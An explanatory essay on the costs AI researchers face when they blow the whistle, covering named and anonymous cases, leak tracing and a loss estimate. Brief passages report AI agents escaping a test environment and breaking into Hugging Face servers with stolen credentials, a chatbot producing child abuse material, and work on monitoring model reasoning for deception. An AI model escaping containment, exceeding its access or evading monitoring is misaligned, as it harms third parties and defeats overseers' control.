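| Frances Haugen, Facebook | The company knew that its products caused harm | Founded a non-profit on social media |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures | Still at Microsoft |
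| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Departing staff had to promise not to criticise the company | Founded an AI forecasting group |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety problems, including with its driver-assistance feature | Unemployed |
| Jack Poulson, Google | The company was building a censored search engine for China | Founded a non-profit that investigates technology companies |

AIWI's tally accounts for only five of the six. Four of them have founded organisations, so AIWI may have left out Haugen's because it deals with social media rather than AI.

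### Gebru, Krupski and the other named cases

Gebru co-led a team at Google that studied AI ethics. In 2020 her manager approved a paper on the risks of large language models, but executives then blocked its publication. Gebru says Google fired her in the dispute that followed, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. About 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting her, members of Congress questioned the company, and Google reorganised its AI ethics work. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

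The paper discussed a technology and didn't accuse Google of wrongdoing, so it wasn't whistleblowing. Her public account of how Google suppressed it comes closer, since many researchers would consider it illegitimate for a company to block a paper because its conclusions are inconvenient. Google said the paper did not meet its standards, so whether she counts as a whistleblower depends partly on whose account is right.

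The public reaction hurt Google's reputation, but Gebru still lost her job. Kenny and Gaffney (2025), in *When whistleblower retaliation backfires*, call this kind of outcome "reprisal reversal", though their study is about Chris Smalls at Amazon. Journalists obtained a senior executive's proposal to make Smalls "the most interesting part of the story", and the proposal became a scandal. A backlash like that may discourage a company from retaliating again, but it doesn't replace the whistleblower's lost income.

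Krupski, a service technician in Norway, had the worst outcome of the six. He raised safety concerns at Tesla after helping to prevent an incident, and AIWI says he then faced surveillance and sanctions. He also took his concerns to American regulators, and AIWI says his reports contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. He won both his legal cases and received about £10,000. That would cover less than five months of the average yearly cost in Kenny and colleagues' survey of whistleblowers who had left their role.

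The others had milder outcomes, as far as outsiders can tell. Poulson spent about a month asking Google for an explanation of its Chinese search project, then resigned and criticised it publicly. Google later dropped the project. Jones complained inside Microsoft, then wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate. Microsoft kept the product on the market but changed some of its safety features. AIWI still listed Jones as a Microsoft employee in March 2026, which rules out dismissal, though Jones's career may have stalled.

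Founding an organisation is also hard to interpret. Someone may do it because they want to, or because no company will hire them. A founder can have more influence than before and a much lower income.

These cases are too few and too unrepresentative to show how likely an AI researcher is to lose their career by speaking out. Even if the six were a random sample, one unemployed person among them would be consistent with a true rate from under 1% to 64%. They are far from random, because AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and has so far published only six with names. Someone who told a manager about a skipped test, got nowhere and quietly left would probably not be among them. Of the six, only Kokotajlo worked for a company whose main business is building advanced AI. Krupski's experience may be a better guide to what happens to technicians who challenge a large employer than to researchers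 whom several laboratories want to hire.

AIWI also reports that all six disclosures led to some change at the company. But disclosures that change nothing rarely become famous, so these cases are a poor guide to whether speaking out works. AIWI also says in its newsletter that the whistleblowers tried internal channels first in all six cases, but its own case summaries include an internal stage for only four, all but Haugen's and Kokotajlo's.

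### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Vested equity means shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned, so losing it is like handing back past wages.

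He refused to sign. AIWI puts the equity at risk at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. By those figures, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000 of its $2.35 million. The threatened loss was about seven times the average total cost in Kenny and colleagues' survey, and he would have lost the money without being dismissed, sued or unemployed.

Kokotajlo appears to have kept his $2 million in equity, though he had good reason to expect to lose it when he refused to sign. After news of the agreements caused an outcry in May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

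According to a post on the forum LessWrong, which AIWI cites, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life, and only five had been publicly confirmed as released. OpenAI may have released the others too, since most people have no reason to announce receiving a letter from a former employer. But someone who never heard about the release, or didn't trust it, might still have kept quiet.

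Kokotajlo qualifies as a whistleblower mainly because he revealed how these agreements worked. Many would call it illegitimate, even if it is legal, for an employer to threaten to take back earned pay unless people stay silent. His general warnings about advanced AI wouldn't qualify unless they also revealed an illegitimate practice.

He later joined other current and former employees of AI companies in signing Right to Warn, an open letter asking the companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. This was advocacy rather than whistleblowing, because the letter mostly proposed new rules. AIWI names six other signatories, listing five as former employees and the sixth, Neel Nanda, as a current Google DeepMind researcher. Nanda's case shows that it was possible to sign the letter and keep one's job, although asking for better protection is much less threatening to a company than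 handing documents to a regulator.

AIWI suggests that Kokotajlo's case influenced both SB 53, a California law that protects some AI whistleblowers, and a proposed federal law, though it says the direct link is unknown. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development. His career has survived, but he spoke out after leaving OpenAI, when it could no longer dismiss or demote him.

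### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on the team responsible for controlling future, more capable AI systems. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and that the personnel department reprimanded him for it.

OpenAI fired him that April. He said the stated reason was a leak, and that the leak was a document on preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had checked it for sensitive information first. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

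His memo to the board was an internal report, and he counts as a whistleblower if the weaknesses he described were serious enough to be illegitimate, not just unwise. It is harder to establish that he lost his job because of the memo, since OpenAI may have sincerely objected to the shared document. He soon published a widely read series of essays on AI and founded an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025.

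He may well be better off financially than if he had stayed. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI retaliated, and his success is a poor guide to how other dismissed researchers will fare, because few of them will raise a billion dollars from investors.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

The dispute over Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni began with a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

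Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

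Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He also said the company gave him its reason only verbally.

A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs. Their explanations differ because the conduct in dispute differs:

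| Researcher | Conduct in dispute | The researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies for an unprecedented investigation |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked for the access to be removed, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident |
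| Balesni | Apparently his work with people outside OpenAI | Senior people supported the work, he consulted his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to preserve "monitorability". Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. The three considered monitorability essential to safety and had helped start a cross-industry paper on it before they joined OpenAI.

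They also deny being the source for a 1 September article in *The Information* about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make such monitoring harder. They say the leak damaged their work with other companies. Rumours inside OpenAI also linked them to a shared board-level memo, but they say nobody at the company ever raised that allegation with them.

OpenAI has not changed its account. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not give details or connect the decision to METR. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

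Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company might enforce that rule only because it disliked the work. The most useful test is how OpenAI treats comparable breaches unrelated to safety. The case for retaliation is weak if an engineer who shared similar details with a supplier would also have lost their job, and much stronger if that engineer would have received only a warning. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to make the comparison.

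The three different explanations for dismissals at about the same time are also hard to interpret. A leak investigation could easily have uncovered unrelated breaches by three people. But a company looking for reasons to remove three critics might produce the same pattern, since most employees have broken some minor rule that a thorough search would find.

### What has happened since the dismissals

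Later in October, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it also removes evidence that could have supported either side. The three researchers therefore can't use the missing messages to show that they shared nothing confidential.

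On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave a deadline of 13 November for answers.

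The lawmakers' label doesn't fit the researchers' own account very well. The researchers say that their work with an outside evaluator was authorised and that they never shared confidential information. If so, they were doing their jobs rather than disclosing wrongdoing. Near and Miceli do count people whose job is to report problems as whistleblowers, so Korbak could qualify if he told METR about something illegitimate that OpenAI had done, but nobody has shown that he did. The researchers' letter to the oversight bodies is closer to whistleblowing, since it alleges that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was frightening staff into silence. But they sent it after OpenAI fired them, so it can't have been the reason they were fired.

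Two other OpenAI employees fit the definition better, because they reported a specific failure to people inside the company who could fix it. According to the House letter, which cites *The New York Times*, they warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. How OpenAI treated the two employees afterwards would be better evidence of the risks of reporting there than the disputed dismissals are.

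Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals, and OpenAI's communications about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They probably heard this from friends, but they are also in a dispute with the company, and their letter doesn't say how many people are afraid. The fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because an employee who doesn't know exactly which rule the three broke can't tell whether a phone call to METR is safe. The letter therefore asks the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right.

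### The "Anthropic whistleblower"

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. CBS News interviewed him that month for *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). On 5 October he spoke at a New York City Council hearing, as WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports. Four days later, CBS News published *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), which included a video about testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower", almost certainly Coxon.

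Coxon wrote in a resignation post on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post helped unite three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill.

Leaving when he did cost Coxon his Anthropic equity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any equity vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Unlike Kokotajlo, he lost something he hadn't yet earned, and Anthropic didn't have to do anything for him to lose it. He would have lost it even if he had resigned without speaking out.

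Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in future. He doesn't count as a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition, because he was warning about what might happen rather than disclosing wrongdoing. Somebody who thinks building such systems is immoral in itself might disagree, but Anthropic was building them openly.

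News organisations often use "whistleblower" more loosely. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, applies it to Coxon, Kokotajlo and a former Google DeepMind employee. The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) describes the departure of Joe Benton, a former manager of a safety team at Anthropic who called for more transparency and independent safeguards. Making these policy proposals doesn't by itself make him a whistleblower either.

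A company has less reason to punish a former employee who says that the whole industry is dangerous than to punish one who hands over evidence of a broken promise. Coxon's friendly reception in Congress is therefore weak evidence that an AI researcher could safely report misconduct. It is too early to judge his career, since he resigned only in September 2026.

### Anonymous disclosures

Many insiders now speak to journalists without giving their names. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of which AIWI judged to concern AI safety. The number of sources per case ranged from one to more than 30.

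In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. In September, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described requests to its Grok chatbot for child sexual abuse material, some of which Grok fulfilled. An anonymous Meta employee disclosed an internal document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it after a news story about it appeared.

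AIWI documented 16 anonymous disclosures in this one year, compared with six named cases over nearly a decade. This doesn't prove that insiders have become more secretive, because AIWI selected both sets and gives no matching count of anonymous stories from earlier years. The difference may simply be due to more journalists covering AI.

The 16 cases also aren't all examples of anonymous whistleblowing by AI company staff. In the case about a military contract with Anthropic, the sources included senior government officials. Another case concerns delays to a data-centre project, which may be embarrassing but not wrongful. A third, about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to more than seven non-profit critics, relied partly on named sources. One of the non-profits lost its insurance coverage, so disputes with AI companies can harm outsiders too.

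Joshua Achiam publicly criticised those subpoenas in October 2025 while leading OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, and said that doing so might put his career at risk. About four months later, OpenAI dissolved the seven-person team and made him its "chief futurist". The new role might be a promotion, a sideways move or a polite way to reduce his influence, and no public evidence links it to his criticism. His case illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a job change is retaliation, even when both the criticism and the change are public.

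Researchers can't even begin that kind of analysis for the anonymous sources. AIWI's entries describe what each story led to, such as police raids or a change in company policy, but not what happened to the people who supplied it. The entries don't show whether a source kept their job or was quietly pushed out by an employer who worked out who they were.

### How companies trace leaks

People who leak anonymously can sometimes still be identified. In February 2026, according to AIWI's summary of reporting by *The Information*, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it a news article, and it compared the text with internal material to find out who had access to the leaked information. The account came from one anonymous source.

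The method works by combining clues. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and an article contains three internal details. If 400 people had access to the first, 300 to the second and 150 to the third, and access to one had nothing to do with access to another, we would expect fewer than one person to have had all three:

*5,000 × 8% × 6% × 3% = 0.72*

In reality, people on the same team read the same documents, so perhaps 40 employees had seen everything. That is still far fewer than 5,000, and a second article could reduce the number again.

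But having access doesn't prove that someone was the source. Even if one of those 40 talked to the journalist, the other 39 didn't, and the source may instead be a colleague who heard the details from one of them. A company that treats everyone on the list as a suspect could punish innocent people. It has a more defensible reason for the search if it uses the list only to decide whom to interview. Companies also have legitimate secrets, such as security weaknesses and the designs of unreleased models, and they can use the same tool to find someone who sold those secrets or someone who reported that a safety test never took place.

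AI workers have an unusual problem here because their employers build the tools that make this kind of search easy. A language model can search an entire company's correspondence, which is far more than a person could read. A source can reduce the risk by leaving out details that only a few people know, but those are often the details that convince a journalist the story is true.

### Surveys of AI company staff

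AIWI has developed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It could show how common fear of retaliation is among people who never appear in the news. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, which channels exist for disclosure and how companies evaluate the concerns they receive. As of June 2026, AIWI was still inviting responses and had not published its planned report, so no results or sample size were available.

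AIWI says its survey doesn't record IP addresses, and respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. To keep out impostors, it asks about small details that only people inside these companies should know. The privacy protections should encourage frightened employees to answer, but they also prevent anyone from calculating a reliable response rate for each company or returning to the same people a year later to see how their careers went.

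Like the workforce surveys, it covers only current employees, so it will miss people such as Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who might have had the most to tell.

Even a successful survey would probably find few people who had faced retaliation. In the 2011 survey of the American workforce, about 6% of all workers had reported something and then faced retaliation. At that rate, 200 respondents from AI companies would include about 13 such people, too few to compare six employers. But 200 responses would be enough to estimate roughly how many staff know their company's reporting policy, or have kept quiet about a concern out of fear.

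## Would a small AI research community raise the costs?

The argument that AI researchers have more to lose than other whistleblowers has five premises:

1. Only a few employers do frontier research, meaning work on the most capable AI systems.
2. Their staff know one another, and share references, co-authors, housing and funders.
3. Employers treat somebody who has reported wrongdoing as a risk.
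4. Much of a researcher's pay is unvested equity.
5. Some researchers need an employer's sponsorship for a visa, or a government's approval for a security clearance, and losing either can close a whole field at once.

If all five are true, an AI researcher who makes a report could lose their career and much of their wealth, where most people would lose a job. But only the first three are about a small community. The other two also apply in larger fields, since a supermarket chain can pay its managers in unvested shares and a foreign nurse can depend on a hospital for her visa.

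Direct evidence from AI companies indicates that there are few employers and that equity makes up much of the pay. The evidence on personal connections is incomplete. The claims about visas, clearances and how other employers treat whistleblowers rely mostly on comparisons with fields such as construction, academic science and intelligence work.

### How few employers there are

The survey that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) developed with Coventry University is for staff at six companies: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. These are roughly the places where an American or British researcher could work on frontier models, although Chinese companies build them too.

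Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had 4,500 in March and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times story that Reuters relayed. Together they employ at least about 10,000 people, but that includes sales staff, lawyers and recruiters, who can easily work elsewhere.

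The number who might see something worth reporting is much smaller. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, the host Nathan Labenz guessed that hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to spot critical problems. Labenz expected only a few dozen of them ever to seriously consider raising an alarm. It's hard to see how many more people could be in that position, since few know how a company trains and tests its newest model.

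Six employers is a dangerously small number for a researcher who insists on working inside a frontier company, but much less so for a good engineer who doesn't mind where she works. Suppose a researcher leaves one of the six, and a job search usually takes six months. If two of the remaining five refuse to consider her, the model used earlier for small professions gives an expected wait of ten months. If she would also be happy at any of 20 start-ups, universities and safety organisations, the same two refusals add only about two weeks to the usual six months.

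The field is also growing quickly. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its September 2026 staff had joined since then. A company growing that fast has plenty of vacancies, and most of its staff have worked together for less than two years, which makes it less like a small community whose members have all known each other for decades.

### How closely the organisations are linked

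The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had between them worked at several of these organisations. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI. Jasmine Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Two of the three were lead authors of the cross-industry paper on monitoring AI reasoning. A manager at any of these places who wanted an opinion of one of them could probably get it from a colleague.

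Senior people also move between the companies. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes Anthropic recruiting co-founders of both OpenAI and xAI. Haranas's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* includes a prominent researcher from Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Both articles cover only famous recruits, so they don't show how often ordinary researchers change companies, but each move gives someone with old friends at one company influence at another.

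News that travels through these connections can help a whistleblower as well as hurt her. Someone who has worked with her for years can judge whether she is careful and honest without relying on a former employer's account. The connections can also give a whistleblower people to consult before deciding what to do. Labenz, an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, thought that the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He consulted friends in the AI safety community before he took his concerns to OpenAI's board. He says OpenAI then dismissed him from the project because he had gone to the board.

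Shared housing and shared funders are the least documented part of the argument. A researcher who rents a room in a house full of colleagues could lose her home as well as her job. Another who lives on a grant might report an organisation that depends on the same foundation, and find that the foundation's staff no longer reply to him. These hypothetical cases don't show how many researchers are in either position, or how often a report leads a landlord or a funder to turn against them.

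Academic science is also closely connected, yet most of the whistleblowers in the 1995 misconduct survey reported little long-term effect on their careers. This is some evidence against the idea that a closely connected field will usually shut out people who report, although investigators had upheld all of these whistleblowers' allegations.

### Whether other employers would see a risk

The size of the field matters only if other companies are reluctant to hire a whistleblower whose own company wants them gone.

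A plausible reason for this reluctance is that every frontier company has secrets that rivals would pay a great deal for. OpenAI publicly said it dismissed the three researchers over a "breach of trust", Chan reports. A rival that believed this might worry about its own secrets, even if it had no objection to their safety work. In a post quoted by Forlini, Wang warned that OpenAI staff who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why".

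That evidence covers only one employer and comes from somebody in a dispute with it. No comparable evidence shows how Google DeepMind or Anthropic would judge a job application from one of the three. The remaining evidence comes from other fields and is mixed. Construction firms in Britain paid to identify and reject workers who complained about safety, whereas the National Health Service seems to have had hostile managers in particular places.

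There is also some evidence that AI companies tolerate a good deal of disagreement. Korbak and colleagues write that before OpenAI dismissed them, they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly there, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. They have little reason to flatter a company that had just fired them, although they want it to return to those practices. They also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition calling for ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. That is between 5% and 9% of the company's roughly 4,500 to 8,000 staff.

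Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than sending a regulator a test report that your employer falsified. Nobody can easily fire 394 people, and the petition did not accuse OpenAI of anything specific. A hiring manager may admire a candidate who signed it but still feel nervous about one who copied internal documents.

The best-known example of a rival hiring a critic has the same limitation. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic that month. He was one of the most respected people in his specialty, and he criticised OpenAI's priorities without handing over evidence of misconduct. His move shows that open criticism needn't end a career in frontier research, but we can infer little from it about what would happen to a little-known engineer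 whose evidence leads to a fine.

### Pay in shares

The evidence on equity is much stronger. Stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's employees had yet to earn a large amount of stock when the company sold shares in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that, as of 19 November, they held restricted stock units for about 1.03 billion shares. These units turn into shares only after an employee has worked for a set time, and none of them had yet met that condition. At the offer price of $83 a share, they were worth about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

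That $16 million is a mean, and the filing doesn't show how the awards are distributed. A few very large awards could account for much of the total, so a typical holding may be far smaller. The value also moves with the share price. At the $115.10 reached on the first day of trading, the mean would be about $22 million.

Employees who leave for any reason lose their unvested equity, and the prospect of losing it may keep them quiet without their employer having to threaten anybody. It may work just as well as a threat to vested equity, and it is less likely to cause a scandal. When OpenAI put departing employees' vested equity at risk unless they promised to stay silent, the threat caused a scandal and the company withdrew it. Nobody would be scandalised that a person who left after two years didn't receive their third and fourth years' shares.

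Some AI companies have made new employees less vulnerable to losing their equity. Most firms make recruits wait 12 months for any equity to vest, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and later removed it, partly so that recruits would take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. xAI reportedly made a similar change. For someone with a $2 million award spread over four years, removing a six-month wait protects at most $250,000, and the other $1.75 million still depends on staying at the company.

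A new employer may also replace what the researcher gave up. Quartz describes a job market in which AI researchers often change companies and can command immediate payouts. A researcher who gets a new $2 million award from a rival has lost some time, but not necessarily any equity. The loss from forfeiting unvested shares therefore depends on whether others in a small research community will still hire the researcher. It is huge if no rival will, but a researcher with several offers may lose nothing.

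### Visas and security clearances

Even a short job search may threaten a foreign researcher's right to stay in the country. People working in the United States on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, normally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country.

If offers arrive at random, as in the earlier model of small professions, the chance of getting one within 60 days is:

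| Usual length of search | No employers refuse | Half of employers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 86% | 63% |
| Six months | 28% | 15% |

These chances are slightly optimistic, since the new employer also has to file a petition before the deadline. A sought-after researcher who could usually find a job in a month would probably be all right if nobody refused to hire her, but blacklisting by half of the field would raise her risk of missing the deadline from 14% to 37%. The same blacklisting would make an American citizen with her skills wait an extra month, which is unpleasant but not a disaster.

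However, she could work for any employer willing to sponsor her, including a bank or an ordinary software firm, and apply to return to frontier research later. She might also prefer to work in London or Paris. The visa's deadline makes a bad outcome much more likely, but it needn't end her career, and she would face the same deadline if she had lost her job for another reason. No figures exist on how many AI researchers have kept quiet because of a visa.

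A security clearance is a government's permission to handle classified information. Unlike a refusal by an individual employer, a single official decision to revoke a clearance can exclude someone from every job that requires one. In the model, the share of employers who refuse rises to 100%, so the wait never ends.

Intelligence work is the closest comparison. John Kiriakou, the former CIA officer who considers himself blacklisted for life, told Bushnell that after prison he spent a year on the minimum wage at a think tank, then six months living on a $400-a-week column. He eventually took a radio job with Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, at about two-thirds of what he had earned before. His legal bill was $1.15 million, of which he had paid $70,000.

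Kiriakou's conviction may explain his exclusion, but he also described Thomas Drake, who raised his concerns about the National Security Agency with his superiors and then with Congress. The government charged Drake with nine felonies. The case later failed, but according to Kiriakou, Drake still worked in an Apple shop for years. So avoiding prison doesn't guarantee a return to one's old career, though two prosecuted men are a poor guide to everyone who holds a clearance.

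For now, most AI researchers don't work on classified projects, so the comparison applies to few of them. That could change as companies do more military work. AIWI's anonymous cases include disclosures about government or military use of systems from Anthropic and xAI. A researcher who specialised in such work and lost their government clearance could still get a civilian job at the same company, an option Kiriakou didn't have at the CIA.

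### An estimate of the loss

A rough formula combines these premises:

*loss = chance of leaving × (pay × years out of work + equity lost) + pay × lasting loss × years*

Dey and colleagues' study of American whistleblowers who sued over fraud supplies the rates: a 45% chance of leaving, 1.1 years out of work, and income that is 8.6% lower for ten years. An employee on $75,000 without equity would then lose:

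*45% × ($75,000 × 1.1) + $75,000 × 8.6% × 10 ≈ $102,000*

That is 1.4 years' pay. For an AI researcher with a $400,000 salary and $2 million in unvested equity, the same rates give:

*45% × ($400,000 × 1.1 + $2,000,000) + $400,000 × 8.6% × 10 ≈ $1.44 million*

The researcher loses 3.6 years' pay, and the other employee loses 1.4. Her equity accounts for the whole difference, because every other part of the formula is a multiple of salary. The size of the AI research community matters only if it makes her job search longer, makes her more likely to leave, or pushes her into lower-paid work afterwards.

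The $400,000 salary is an assumption, but Anthropic's accounts suggest it is realistic. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the company's staff costs above $100,000 per person per month, most of it in stock. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel, and its cash pay was $510 million higher than a year earlier. Total personnel spending a year earlier was about $538 million, so cash pay in early 2026 must have been between $510 million and about $1.05 billion. If Anthropic averaged 4,000 employees over those six months, cash pay was between $255,000 and $524,000 per employee per year.

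The $2 million in equity may be too low. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year would leave somebody with two years still to vest about $3 million short if they left, and the mean at Anthropic is $16 million. The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the $400,000 example | Loss | Years of salary |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.44 million | 3.6 |
| No unvested equity | $542,000 | 1.4 |
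| New employer replaces half the equity | $992,000 | 2.5 |
| $16 million in unvested equity | $7.74 million | 19 |
| 67% chance of leaving | $1.98 million | 4.9 |
| Half of employers refuse, doubling the time out of work | $1.64 million | 4.1 |
| Pay 30% lower for ten years | $2.3 million | 5.7 |
| 5% chance of leaving and no lasting loss | $122,000 | 0.3 |

Doubling the time out of work adds about $200,000 to the original estimate, while a permanent move to worse-paid work adds roughly $860,000. The small size of the field is therefore more likely to do serious damage by keeping someone out of frontier research for good than by making them wait another year for a job. Nobody has measured how often AI researchers are permanently shut out in this way.

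The formula exaggerates the difference between the two employees because it counts equity as part of the researcher's loss but not as part of her pay. If the $2 million is four years' worth of shares, she earns $900,000 a year, and her $1.44 million loss is only 1.6 years' pay. If we also apply the 8.6% lasting loss to her full pay, the total rises to $1.87 million, or 2.1 years' pay. By this measure she still loses more relative to her pay than the employee on $75,000, but the gap is much smaller than when her loss is counted as 3.6 years' pay.

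The average also combines very different outcomes. On these assumptions, a researcher who leaves loses $2.8 million, while one who stays loses $344,000. Losing the same number of years' pay also causes some people more hardship than others. A researcher with $5 million in vested shares can lose $2.8 million and still never need to work again. An employee on $75,000 who leaves loses $82,500 in expected pay over 1.1 years and could lose their home.

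All of these rates come from people who filed False Claims Act suits, which is the biggest reason for caution. Those whistleblowers were in serious conflict with their employers, and most worked in industries where demand for workers was far lower than it is for AI researchers. The true chance of leaving could also be as high as 67%, and the 8.6% is only an indirect measure of lost income. If the company accepts an internal report and fixes the problem, the last row of the table is probably more accurate, though its 5% is only a guess. The formula also leaves out legal bills, illness and any reward.

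### Whom the demand for talent protects

Competition for researchers is the best reason to doubt that AI whistleblowers will do as badly as others. Fortune's 2025 article describes the balance of power as having shifted, for now, to the employees whom every company wants. Such a researcher can leave after a dispute and expect several calls from other companies within a week. She might be out of work for a month, and a new employer might replace all her equity. The main term left in the formula is then the lasting loss, which there is little reason to expect in her case.

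This protection depends on a researcher being hard to replace. Rivals compete for people they have heard of, and an analyst two years out of university, or someone who keeps a testing system running, may be very good at their job without anybody outside the team knowing it. Haranas's lists of celebrated recruits contain no junior staff. A junior employee's next job may depend almost entirely on one manager's reference. If companies need fewer researchers in future, the protection will weaken for everybody else too.

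A company may be glad to hire somebody who exposed a competitor's broken promise, but it has much less reason to hire somebody who exposed a practice that it follows too. If all six companies were leaving failed tests out of their safety reports, the first person to tell a regulator would threaten every employer in the field.

Fame can help whistleblowers, and AIWI's review found that all six of its named whistleblowers attracted public support. But fame can also make it harder to find work, because a nationally reported case reaches every possible employer, whether the field has six companies or six hundred. The size of the community matters more for unknown whistleblowers, whose names would never get beyond the first company in a larger field. They are also the least likely to have support from journalists or members of Congress.

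Some free help is available to people without fame or money. Koch's organisation runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without giving confidential details or naming their employer. It can also introduce them to groups such as The Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project, which offer free legal advice and counselling, and can sometimes arrange money for legal costs. This could spare a junior employee a large expense, and an expert might keep someone from risking their career over a misunderstanding.

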